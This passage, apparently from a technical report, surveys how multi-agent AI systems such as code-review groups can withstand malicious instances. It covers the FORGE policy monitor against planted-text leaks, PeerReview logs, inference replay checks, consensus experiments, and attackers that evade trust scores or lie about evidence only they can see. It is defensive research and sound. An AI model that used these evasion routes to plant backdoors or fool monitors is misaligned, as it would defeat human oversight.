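The stated payoffs were also a poor predictor of the agents' behaviour. In a version without an adversary, the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, and all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. With identical payoffs, all four hunted stag in every round when the program hid the same messages without telling them and the prompt left out the number of players.

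### When the designer misjudges a payoff

Critics of rational-adversary models can object that one misjudged payoff may void the guarantee, as when the attacker on the seven-reviewer group wants to block a fix. A payoff can be misjudged even when the order of the adversary's preferences is right. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues consider agents that each hold a share of a secret, as a company might divide a release key among its reviewers. An agent might collect the others' shares while withholding its own. To discourage this, the agents exchange shares over several rounds, and each round involves the real secret only with probability α. If an agent withholds its share in a decoy round, the exchange ends and nobody learns the secret.

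Suppose an agent values everyone learning the secret at 10, being the only one to learn it at 15, and nobody learning it at 0. Withholding has an expected payoff of at most 15α, so the agent gains nothing by withholding if α is 2/3 or less. But if being the only one to learn the secret is actually worth 100, the expected payoff of withholding at α = 2/3 is about 67, compared with 10 for cooperating. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues show that the designer doesn't need these numbers if the coalition contains fewer than a third of the agents. As in the results of Groce and colleagues, tolerating more adversaries requires knowing more about what they want.

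Defenders of mixed models can reply that the BAR model and (k,t)-robustness allow for such mistakes. An instance with unexpected payoffs counts as one of the f or t arbitrary members, and the guarantee holds as long as there are not too many of them. This is a good answer when the mistakes are isolated, as when one student in the dormitory enjoys destroying other people's backups. It is weaker for AI instances that share a model or a prompt, because a designer who misjudges one of them has probably misjudged the others too. If seven reviewers are identical, for example, one misjudgment could make all seven count as arbitrary when the guarantee tolerates only two.

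The consequences also depend on which guarantee the incentives support. In the system built by Aiyer and colleagues, rational members stop taking part when they no longer benefit, which can halt the service but doesn't compromise safety. A company could likewise choose the number of reviewers and the quorum on the assumption that up to f reviewers might do anything, and use deposits only to encourage operators to respond promptly. If it misjudged what the operators wanted and they only stopped responding, urgent fixes might be late, but the honest reviewers would not reach conflicting decisions.

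## What can be prevented, what can only be detected, and what can be neither

Suppose a malicious reviewer, C, tries to push its own code straight to the company's servers, sends conflicting verdicts to A and B, and misreports the contents of a file that only it can open. A program outside C can block the push. If C can send whatever messages it likes, the other reviewers can't stop the conflicting verdicts, but they can prove afterwards that C sent them. The false report may leave no trace. Whether each act can be prevented or detected doesn't depend on what C wants, whereas the effect of deposits and other incentives does.

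### Blocking actions from outside

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that checks agents' actions before they take effect. It treats every language model as untrusted and assumes nothing about how the model reasons. Code wrapped around the agents' tools records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When an agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the following happens:

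1. The wrapper code suspends the action.
2. A *reference monitor*, a program that every such action has to pass through, checks the action and its history against the company's policy.
3. If any rule forbids the action, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent why. If a rule allows the action and none forbids it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, the monitor follows a default that the company has chosen.

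Companies write the policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules originally developed for databases. One rule in the paper stops planted text from causing leaks:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads along the recorded links. The secrecy label spreads the same way. An agent that has read an outsider's document may still email outsiders until it also reads a secret file. The monitor blocks the flow of information that a planted instruction would cause, so it doesn't need to recognise the instruction itself.

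Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to a coding agent, with a policy that blocks any push to the shared repository until a passing security scan has followed every edit. In one scenario, the agent wrote a search function that would have let attackers run their own database commands. The monitor blocked the push, so the agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent repaired the code and, once the code passed the scans, pushed it. The monitor reads the scanner's output directly, so the agent can't get a push through by falsely claiming that the scan passed.

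This protection works for any number of malicious instances, because the monitor doesn't count votes. The exception is a policy that relies on the agents' own judgement. If the rule allows a push once two reviewers approve, an attacker who controls two reviewers can satisfy it, so the company must again assume a limit on f.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded events and links are accurate. A company therefore has to trust the wrapper code, the record and the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about actions that go through channels the wrapper code doesn't cover.

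In one test, a planted document told an agent to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only safeguard was a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the five trials under any of three policy settings, and it still completed its legitimate task every time. Five trials are few, but a larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted-text attacks, with 949 attacked runs and 97 ordinary ones in each of five sweeps. Every agent in the table below had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

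| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model-selected list of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on individual actions | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the action. Without those attacks, the success rates under the two FORGE policies fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes involve the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check in this test.

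With this security, the agent completes far fewer tasks. The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, which rules out much ordinary work. The other policy allows more, because permission depends on whether the user requested the action and whether its target is legitimate. The checks are fast, with a median of less than a millisecond in a separate test on customer-service tasks.

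FORGE can prevent only the harms that its policy describes. A rule can require a passing scan, but code with a back door that the scanner doesn't recognise will still satisfy the rule. A monitor cannot check "approve only sound changes" against a record of events. The policy may also fail to express what the company meant. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written requirements into Datalog, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct and say that someone must validate it before use.

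### Proving misconduct from logs

When a company can't block a deviation, it may still be able to prove that it happened. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general system for this. Each machine has a set of *witnesses*, which are other machines that check its behaviour. Applied to the reviewers, it works as follows:

1. **Log.** C records everything it sends and receives in a log to which it can only add. Each entry k has a sequence number s, a type t, some content c and a hash h, calculated as

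   hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

   where ‖ means "joined to". Each hash includes the previous one, so changing an old entry would change every later hash.
2. **Commit.** With every message, C sends a signed copy of its latest sequence number and hash. This commits C to its whole log up to that point. The recipient returns a similar signed statement to show that it has logged the message.
3. **Compare.** A and B forward C's signed hashes to C's witnesses, who ask C for the part of the log that connects them. If C has kept one log for A and another for B, it can't produce a single log that matches both.
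4. **Replay.** The witnesses start a reference copy of C's software from a saved state, feed it the inputs in the log and compare its outputs with those that C recorded. Any difference proves that C departed from its program.
5. **Challenge.** If C doesn't answer a witness or acknowledge a message, the others treat it as suspect. C can clear itself by responding, and until then they can refuse to deal with it.
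6. **Share.** The witnesses pass on their evidence, which every other reviewer can check for itself.

PeerReview guarantees that if C breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest machine, the honest machines will eventually expose or permanently suspect either C or an accomplice that passed on the effects. It also guarantees that they will never expose an honest machine, and that any suspicion of one will be temporary.

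These guarantees hold even if most of the group is malicious, because an honest witness's evidence doesn't need majority support. PeerReview requires only one honest member among C and its witnesses, so f witnesses are enough. In a group of four reviewers with two malicious members, each reviewer needs only two witnesses, although such a group is too small to guarantee a sound joint decision.

Certain detection takes many messages, and Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits the system to hundreds of machines. Accepting a small risk makes it much cheaper. If a fraction φ of N machines may be faulty, and the company accepts a probability P that some machine has only faulty witnesses, then the number of witnesses per machine is

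ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ, rounded up.

With 100 reviewers, 20% of them malicious, certainty takes 20 witnesses each. Accepting a risk of 0.1% reduces this to eight.

The proof comes only after the fault, and Haeberlen and colleagues say that this kind of accountability is not enough on its own when a fault does irreversible damage, as when a cash machine dispenses money. In code review, an attacker may use the back door before the witnesses finish their replay. Detection still helps a group that relies on voting, because promptly removing one malicious reviewer makes it less likely that more than f malicious reviewers will be active at once.

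The replay also enforces only what the protocol specifies. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow a contribution of zero, the system can't expose users who contribute nothing. Similarly, if the review protocol allows a verdict of "no opinion", C can give that verdict every time without breaking any rule.

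### Which faults honest instances can detect

PeerReview is one design, and a better one might catch more. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, worked out what any design can achieve if the only evidence consists of signed messages. They take a group of honest instances and a set of suspects, and ask whether the honest instances can identify at least one faulty suspect without permanently accusing anyone honest. Every fault falls into one of four classes:

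| Class | What the honest instances can infer | Example | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission fault | The suspects sent messages that honest instances would never send | C signs "approve" for A and "reject" for B | Yes |
| Omission fault | The suspects failed to send a message that they owed | C never sends its verdict | Yes, though a late message can clear the suspect |
| Ambiguous fault | Someone is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | C is the only suspect, but D may be to blame | No |
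| Non-observable fault | Everything they have seen is consistent with a group in which all are honest | C misreports a file that only it can open | No |

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate ambiguity with a sum. Two instances each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the total to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, at least one of the other three must be faulty, but it can't tell which. If the protocol is changed so that the third instance has to attach the signed numbers it received, the fourth can check whether the third added wrongly or one of the numbers was out of range.

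The impossibility proof for non-observable faults is similar to the argument about three reviewers and one liar. For any such fault, there is another possible run in which every instance is honest and the instances that were honest in the first run receive the same messages. To detect the fault without making false accusations, they would have to accuse someone in the first run and nobody in the second, on identical evidence.

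Detecting silence (omission faults) takes more messages than detecting contradictions (commission faults), because nobody can prove that a message will never arrive, so a suspicion of silence can always turn out to be wrong. In a group of n instances, up to f of them faulty, the honest instances must in the worst case send f + 2 messages for every message of the original protocol to catch commission faults, and 3f + 4 to catch omissions. If they must also agree on whom they suspect, and about half the group or more may be faulty, the number for omissions rises to (n − 1)². With seven reviewers, four of them malicious, the three figures are 6, 16 and 36.

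### Replaying a language model

PeerReview's fourth step requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so a witness that demanded an exact match would accuse honest reviewers. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), which then changes the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same input through one model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

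One solution is to compare something that rounding barely affects. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. A checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their *exponent*, the part of a number that gives its rough size, or if the finer differences are too large. Honest runs on various hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67.

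TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in their own experiments, so its error rates may be higher elsewhere. They also expect slight changes to a prompt or a model's weights to be much harder to detect. The checks are quick because the checker can process the whole text at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Checking only a random sample reduces the computation further.

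Random checks are better at finding persistent faults than isolated ones. If a company replays 5% of reviews and every check is reliable, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified review when there are 60, but only a 5% chance when there is just one.

Records of this kind also have a gap that matters for verdicts. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, they show that a text is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore check the choice of tokens too. A model gives each possible next token a score, the surrounding program adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. If the operator and the checker use the same *seed*, the number that determines the noise, the checker can repeat the choice. For each token, it calculates

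δ = (total for the checker's own choice) − (total for the token in the text).

The result is zero when the two tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time. Large values of δ suggest that something other than the stated model and settings produced the text.

With false alarms limited to 1%, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version within 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the method could reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the checker's hardware matched the operator's, but not when honest runs from different hardware were pooled. The checker needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use the method on a model whose developer keeps them secret.

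A false-alarm rate of 1% weakens PeerReview's guarantee that it never exposes an honest machine. At that rate, a company that tested each of seven honest reviewers once a day would get at least one false alarm on about 25 days a year. A failed test would therefore justify investigating a reviewer but wouldn't prove that it had cheated.

More recent work tries to restore exact replay. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of the apparent randomness is repeatable if the checker knows the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the model was split across chips and how many requests the server processed together. Only the last changes often, so the operator has to record just one extra number each time the model runs. With this information, Cankaya's runs matched bit for bit, except with some software for models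 compressed to whole numbers, where the order of additions depends on timing. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip in software on an ordinary processor, so a checker may not need the same hardware as the operator.

Operators can instead use software that always adds in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released such software in 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs. Cankaya puts the loss in a server's throughput at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for the basic version. Operators can also calculate only with whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. But *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) warns that repeatable results alone don't provide a protocol against a dishonest server. A company would still need signed logs and witnesses, as in PeerReview.

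Cryptographic proofs let a checker confirm a computation without repeating it, but they have been extremely slow to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that with one 2024 system, proving a 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model would take about 23 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and reports a run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

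### Checking the software and the weights

*Hardware attestation* checks what software a machine has loaded instead of what the machine has produced. A chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the software can't read. A and B could use this to confirm that C's computer is running the approved program before they accept C's verdicts. Haeberlen and colleagues noted that attestation detects modified software but needs special hardware, a trusted operating-system kernel and an organisation to certify the hardware and software.

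Attestation is less informative if nobody knows exactly what the fingerprint should be. Developers often sign a model's original weights, while operators run a compressed version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that honest operators can get slightly different weights when they compress the same model in different software environments, so a checker has to allow for these differences. In the paper's tests, a rule that allowed for them still caught every model in which an attacker had altered at least 0.2% of the weights, but smaller changes could pass as honest variation.

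Similar checks can cover training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals a record of each training step and later replays some of the steps. Its test audit rejected a 100-step training run that contained two false progress reports and one skipped update. A company that bought a reviewer model from a supplier could use this kind of audit to confirm that the supplier had trained it as stated.

### What a verified run shows

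All these methods establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. *Sable* (2026), which presents a new cryptographic proof system, defines this claim precisely. The statement to be proved contains a commitment to the weights, the rules for choosing tokens, the prompt, the output and a random number from the client. Proving it does not establish that the output is true or that the model acted in the client's interest.

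In code review, these methods are most useful if someone has replaced C's software or secretly substituted another model. They don't detect a hostile aim that was already in the approved weights, like the one Ju and colleagues trained into an agent. The witnesses' reference copy would have the same weights, so it would approve the same back door and the replay would match.

Planted text has a similar effect. If C approves a change because of a planted code comment, a replay with the same comment will probably end in the same approval. C has then violated its specification while still following its program. The log preserves the comment, but an investigator has to read the log to find it and judge that C should not have obeyed it.

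### Deviations that no protocol can rule out

Cryptographers don't expect a protocol to prevent a malicious participant from refusing to take part, replacing its real input with another, or stopping before the end. Oded Goldreich gives this standard list in the second volume of his textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2004).

The first two are unavoidable even if the reviewers have a perfectly honest referee who receives each verdict in private, counts the verdicts, and announces the result. C could still send nothing, or send "approve" after finding a back door, and the referee couldn't know what C had really found. No protocol could do better, since a protocol is a way of managing without a referee.

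**Refusing to take part** is usually visible, and a group can plan for it. If the quorum is at most n − f, the honest reviewers can decide without the malicious ones. They can also replace C, but they can't make it review anything.

**Substituting an input** is harder to deal with, because the false input looks like any other. Signatures prove that C sent the verdict, and PeerReview can show that everyone received the same one. Neither reveals what verdict C would have sent if it had been honest.

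**Stopping early** matters most when C has already learned something that the others haven't, for example when an agent collects everyone else's shares of a secret and withholds its own. If most participants are honest, a protocol can give them enough information to finish without C. Without an honest majority, there is no general solution, because in any exchange of messages someone may learn the result first and leave.

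An AI instance can also disclose information it has legitimate access to, such as the source code it reviews. If the recipient is malicious too, no honest instance receives the message, so PeerReview can't expose the leak.

An external monitor can prevent some disclosures by blocking certain recipients or channels. It is less reliable when C may write to someone but not tell them everything. Palumbo and colleagues tried monitoring a personal assistant that could tell a manager when its user was free, but not why the user was busy at other times. A language model read each reply before delivery. In their example, it stopped a message that mentioned doctor's appointments, and the assistant then sent only the free and busy times. They describe this check as inherently probabilistic, and any reply it wrongly lets through is a breach of privacy, so restricting what C can read is more dependable.

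### When only one instance has seen the evidence

Suppose a change adds a page that displays customer records. A settings file controls who can open the page, and only C, the security reviewer, has permission to read that file. The file gives access to everyone on the internet, but C tells A, B and D that it gives access only to staff.

The four reviewers then use the message exchange of Lamport and colleagues, which can withstand one liar. C sends the same false statement to everyone, and A, B and D relay it accurately. All three record that only staff can open the page, and they approve the change. The protocol has worked as proved, but it has spread C's falsehood to every honest reviewer. More relaying or a larger group would not help, because every copy of the statement comes from C.

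Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. PeerReview's log doesn't solve it. When C receives a message from another reviewer, the sender's signature confirms its contents. A file on C's own computer has no such signature, so the witnesses know only what C says it read. An honest reviewer whose file restricted access to staff would have sent the same report, so the lie is a non-observable fault.

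The company can fix this by having a trusted file server do the reading instead of C. The server signs the contents and sends them to C, so the signed copy becomes part of the evidence, and any witness with permission to see it can compare it with C's report. FORGE's rule about security scans works for the same reason, since the monitor gets the result from the scanner and not from the agent.

Otherwise, the group needs a second observer. If D can also read the file and reports that everyone has access, A and B know that at least one report is wrong, though not which. A third observer can settle the matter if only one of the three may be wrong. More generally, if up to f observers may lie and the honest ones read accurately,

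- f + 1 observers are enough to reveal a false report, because at least one of them is honest and will contradict it;
- 2f + 1 observers are enough to correct it, because the majority is honest.

If up to two observers may be lying, a company needs three observers to raise the alarm and five to settle the question by vote. It may need fewer if the file they reported on is unchanged, since a trusted person can open it once two reports conflict. That check isn't possible if the reports were about something temporary, such as an error message that appeared once during a test.

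The observers must examine the evidence independently. If D reads C's summary instead of the file, D adds nothing, and observers who share a source can all make the same mistake. Systems that divide work among specialists, as Cloudflare's does, are particularly vulnerable to this.

A second observer also helps more with facts than with judgements. Two honest reviewers who open the same settings file should agree on who has access. But they may disagree about whether the new page is safe enough to release, so conflicting verdicts don't show that either reviewer has lied.

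## Whether language-model agents follow an agreement procedure

Proofs that a protocol tolerates lying instances assume that the honest instances follow it. Conventional software does this reliably, but a language model that receives its task in a prompt may misread a message, change its answer for no good reason or stop too early, even when nobody is attacking. Researchers have therefore tested how often groups of such agents agree, with and without malicious members.

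### Agreeing on a number

In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, the honest agents must all agree on a number that one of them started with. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. A program ends the run once at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. The agents have no reason to prefer one number over another.

Without adversaries, a few lines of ordinary code would solve this game in one round by having each agent announce its number and then adopt the smallest number announced. Agents running on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models, reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without an adversary.

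| Runs without an adversary | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Removing the warning also halved the time the larger model took to agree. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as omitting any reference to malicious agents, but it tells the agents that there are none and that they should trust one another. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a neutral prompt might give a result in between.

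The prompt had a similar effect in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, where agents cooperated far less once told that some messages were hidden from them. The paper suggests they may have started to worry about the intentions of players they couldn't see. A company that warns its reviewers about malicious colleagues may likewise make it harder for the honest ones to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs per setting. Even one disruptive agent made agreement collapse. Most failed runs timed out and few ended in an invalid decision, so the adversaries mainly damaged liveness.

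The design of the game partly explains this result. Under their prompt, the disruptive agents would win if the deadline passed without agreement, so they did not need to steer the group towards a particular number. The stopping rule also helped them. With three or four disruptive agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if they all vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop. With four disruptive agents, the group has twelve members, one fewer than the classical bound requires.

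No procedure could guarantee validity in this game. If nine agents announce nine different numbers, and one agent is malicious but otherwise behaves honestly, the others can't know which number to avoid.

The prompts also gave the honest agents no procedure to follow. They instructed each agent to look at what most of the others were proposing and to propose a number that would help the group agree. The experiment therefore shows that small models are poor at improvising a protocol, but it didn't test how well they would carry out an explicit one, such as "adopt the smallest number you have received".

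### Discarding the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and varied the number of malicious agents, f. Under the one-third bound, a suitable algorithm exists if 15 + f ≥ 3f + 1, so such an algorithm could tolerate up to seven malicious agents. They prompted some malicious agents to push the numbers up and others to push them down. A trial succeeded if all fifteen honest agents held the same number after the last round, even if none of them had started with it.

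The honest agents often failed with far fewer than seven adversaries. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from the classical literature, in which ordinary code sorts the other agents' numbers and removes the f highest and the f lowest before the model receives them. The table gives success rates over ten trials per setting. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

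| Temperature | Malicious agents | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

To see how the filter works, suppose seven reviewers rate the risk of a change from 0 to 50, and up to two of them may be malicious. The honest ratings are 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and the malicious ones are 49 and 50. With f = 2, the filter removes two ratings from each end:

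20, 22, 23, 25, 27, 49, 50 → 23, 25, 27.

The average falls from 30.9, which is higher than any honest rating, to 25. The filter also discards two honest ratings, but it doesn't need to identify the liars. Each surviving rating has f discarded ratings above it. At least one of these f + 1 ratings, counting the survivor, is honest, so the survivor can't be higher than every honest rating. Likewise, it can't be lower than all of them.

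Malicious reviewers can still push honest reviewers toward different values by sending numbers inside the honest range. Suppose they both send 27 to A and 20 to B. After filtering, A has 23, 25 and 27, which average 25, while B has 20, 22 and 23, which average 21.7. In the classical algorithm, every agent applies a fixed averaging rule and repeats the exchange, which brings the honest values as close together as required. Anand and Pappas let the language model choose the next number instead, so the classical proof doesn't cover their agents.

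Their adversaries were also easy to filter out. They pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and nobody told them about the filter. Each also sent the same number to everyone. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. The weakness of the adversaries also explains why the filter kept working with more than seven of them, which is beyond the number covered by the theoretical guarantee.

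The main comparison used 30 trials per setting, but results from ten trials can vary widely by chance. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. In another test without the filter, groups with two adversaries agreed in 40% of trials with ten rounds, 70% with twenty and 20% with thirty. Anand and Pappas attribute such variation to the small number of trials. Groups with six adversaries never agreed, regardless of the number of rounds.

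A company would rarely know how many of its agents were malicious. Anand and Pappas therefore set the filter to f = 6 and tested it with zero, two and four actual adversaries. All the filtered groups agreed, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of the unfiltered ones. The filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% even with no adversaries, so it also seems to protect honest agents from one another's stray numbers.

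The filter helped little in a network where some agents could not contact each other directly. In theory, that network is safe with up to four adversaries, and its agents usually agreed without the filter. The filter also works only for values that a program can put in order, so written answers need other methods.

### Stronger models and larger groups

By late 2026, the models in both experiments were far behind the strongest available. Better models agree more often. In *AgentsNet*, a benchmark by Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), groups of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on 0 or 1, with no malicious members and messages only between neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67% of runs.

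This task is easier than the number game because it has no validity requirement, so a group whose agents all always answer 0 would get full marks. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85% in the small groups to almost zero with 100 agents. In the transcripts, some groups chose a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy they never mentioned to their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including errors.

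De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how group size affects agreement. Their agents took turns choosing between two options after seeing everybody's current choice. Let m be the lead of the first option divided by the size of the group, so m = 0.2 if 30 agents out of 50 favour it. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

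P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With m = 0.2, an agent joins the majority 60% of the time if β = 1 and 77% of the time if β = 3. In most models, β fell as the group grew, until agreement became practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Explanations for the limit differ. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to models' difficulty perceiving a narrow majority in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues found that models did not do much worse on simple counting tasks when the lists were longer, and they linked the limit to the social framing of the prompt. A program that counts the votes avoids both problems.

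Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thirty-six agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half would earn £0.20 if the group agreed on red and £0.15 if it agreed on blue, the other half would earn the reverse, and no agent would earn anything if the group failed to agree. Each agent saw only its neighbours' colours. The table shows how many of 30 games ended in agreement.

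| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected agents | 28 | 30 |
| "Small world", with many short cuts | 23 | 30 |
| Nine close-knit clusters of four | 0 | 18 |

In total, GPT-5.6 Sol groups agreed in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, under a wider range of conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its preferred colour more readily, and its agents used messages to report what was happening beyond their immediate neighbourhood.

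With clusters, following the majority can fail even when every agent does it well. If all four members of a cluster are red, each sees mostly red around it and has no reason to change, even if the next cluster is entirely blue. Jones and colleagues found that groups which had not agreed by round 30 usually stayed stuck.

Language-model agents can reach agreement on a wrong answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) reconstructed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle and gave each agent one participant's initial answer. The agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. When Shao changed the puzzle so that models couldn't rely on a memorised answer, groups using a reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

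### One agent that never changes its mind

The willingness to give way that helped GPT-5.6 Sol agree could also help a malicious agent. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this risk with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another's opinions. Let bᵢ(t) be agent i's opinion in round t, for example the probability it assigns to a change being safe, and let sᵢ be its initial opinion. Then

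bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here γᵢ is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, αᵢ is the weight it gives its current opinion compared with its neighbours' opinions, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to neighbour j.

If nobody is attached to an initial opinion (γ = 0) and exactly one agent never moves (α = 1), all the agents connected to it eventually adopt its opinion. Suppose several reviewers with α = 0.5 are certain that a change is unsafe (b = 0) and hear only from a malicious coordinator, C, which always says 1. Their opinions move to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and pass 0.99 after seven rounds. Some attachment to their initial opinions would limit this shift, and with γ = 0.2 they would settle at about 0.67.

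C's influence also depends on its position. The first column of figures below shows what the model's formulas predict for a group of six with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, where agents that hear from several others give C a fifth of their attention. The second column shows the average result of Abedini and colleagues' experiments with language-model agents.

| Attacker's position | Its share of the final average opinion, by formula | Attack success in experiments |
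|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | 65% |
| Group in which everyone talks to everyone | 40% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable. In the experiments, six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The attacker's prompt gave it a random wrong answer to defend. Attack success is the proportion of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It counts only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. The six models included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

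When one agent coordinates the others, they are usually connected in a star, so a company should protect its coordinator most carefully. The attack doesn't require a break-in. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a provider that configures its own agent to steer a joint decision in its favour, using only the normal channels.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula afterwards to the probabilities that the agents reported; the agents never calculated it themselves. It accounted for 85–98% of the variation, depending on the model and benchmark. When fitted to the early rounds only, it still predicted the last three fairly well. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reached a different conclusion with models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights. In its tests, the connections between agents were a poor predictor of where the group ended up,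 and some models confidently agreed on false claims. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the formula fitted worst for the smallest model that Abedini and colleagues tested.

Abedini and colleagues tested three defences:

- **More stubborn honest agents.** Prompts that make agents hold on to their views reduce the attacker's influence, but they also make it harder for honest agents to correct one another and agree.
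- **More honest agents.** Going from four agents to eight generally diluted the attacker's influence, at the price of more computation. It could not fully make up for an attacker at the centre of a star.
- **Trust scores.** The system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers and attaches a score to each agent's messages. The prompt tells the others to favour high scores over a simple majority.

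Trust scores worked best against a simple attacker but backfired against one that answered the ten test questions correctly and then began lying. The table gives attack success for three of the models.

| Attacker and defence | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attacker, no defence | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Simple attacker, initial test | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Attacker that passes the test, initial test only | 61% | 83% | 95% |
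| Attacker that passes the test, initial test and later checks | 8% | 35% | 15% |

If agents are tested only at the start, the attacker keeps its high score permanently, and the prompt tells honest agents to follow it. Random checks on 20% of later questions repaired much of the damage, but against a simple attacker, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B still did worse than with no defence. The tests also require a trusted owner who knows some of the answers. An attacker that lies about only one kind of decision might never be tested on that kind. In code review, for example, C could report every planted bug and lie only to approve its own back door.

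### Prompted agents or ordinary code

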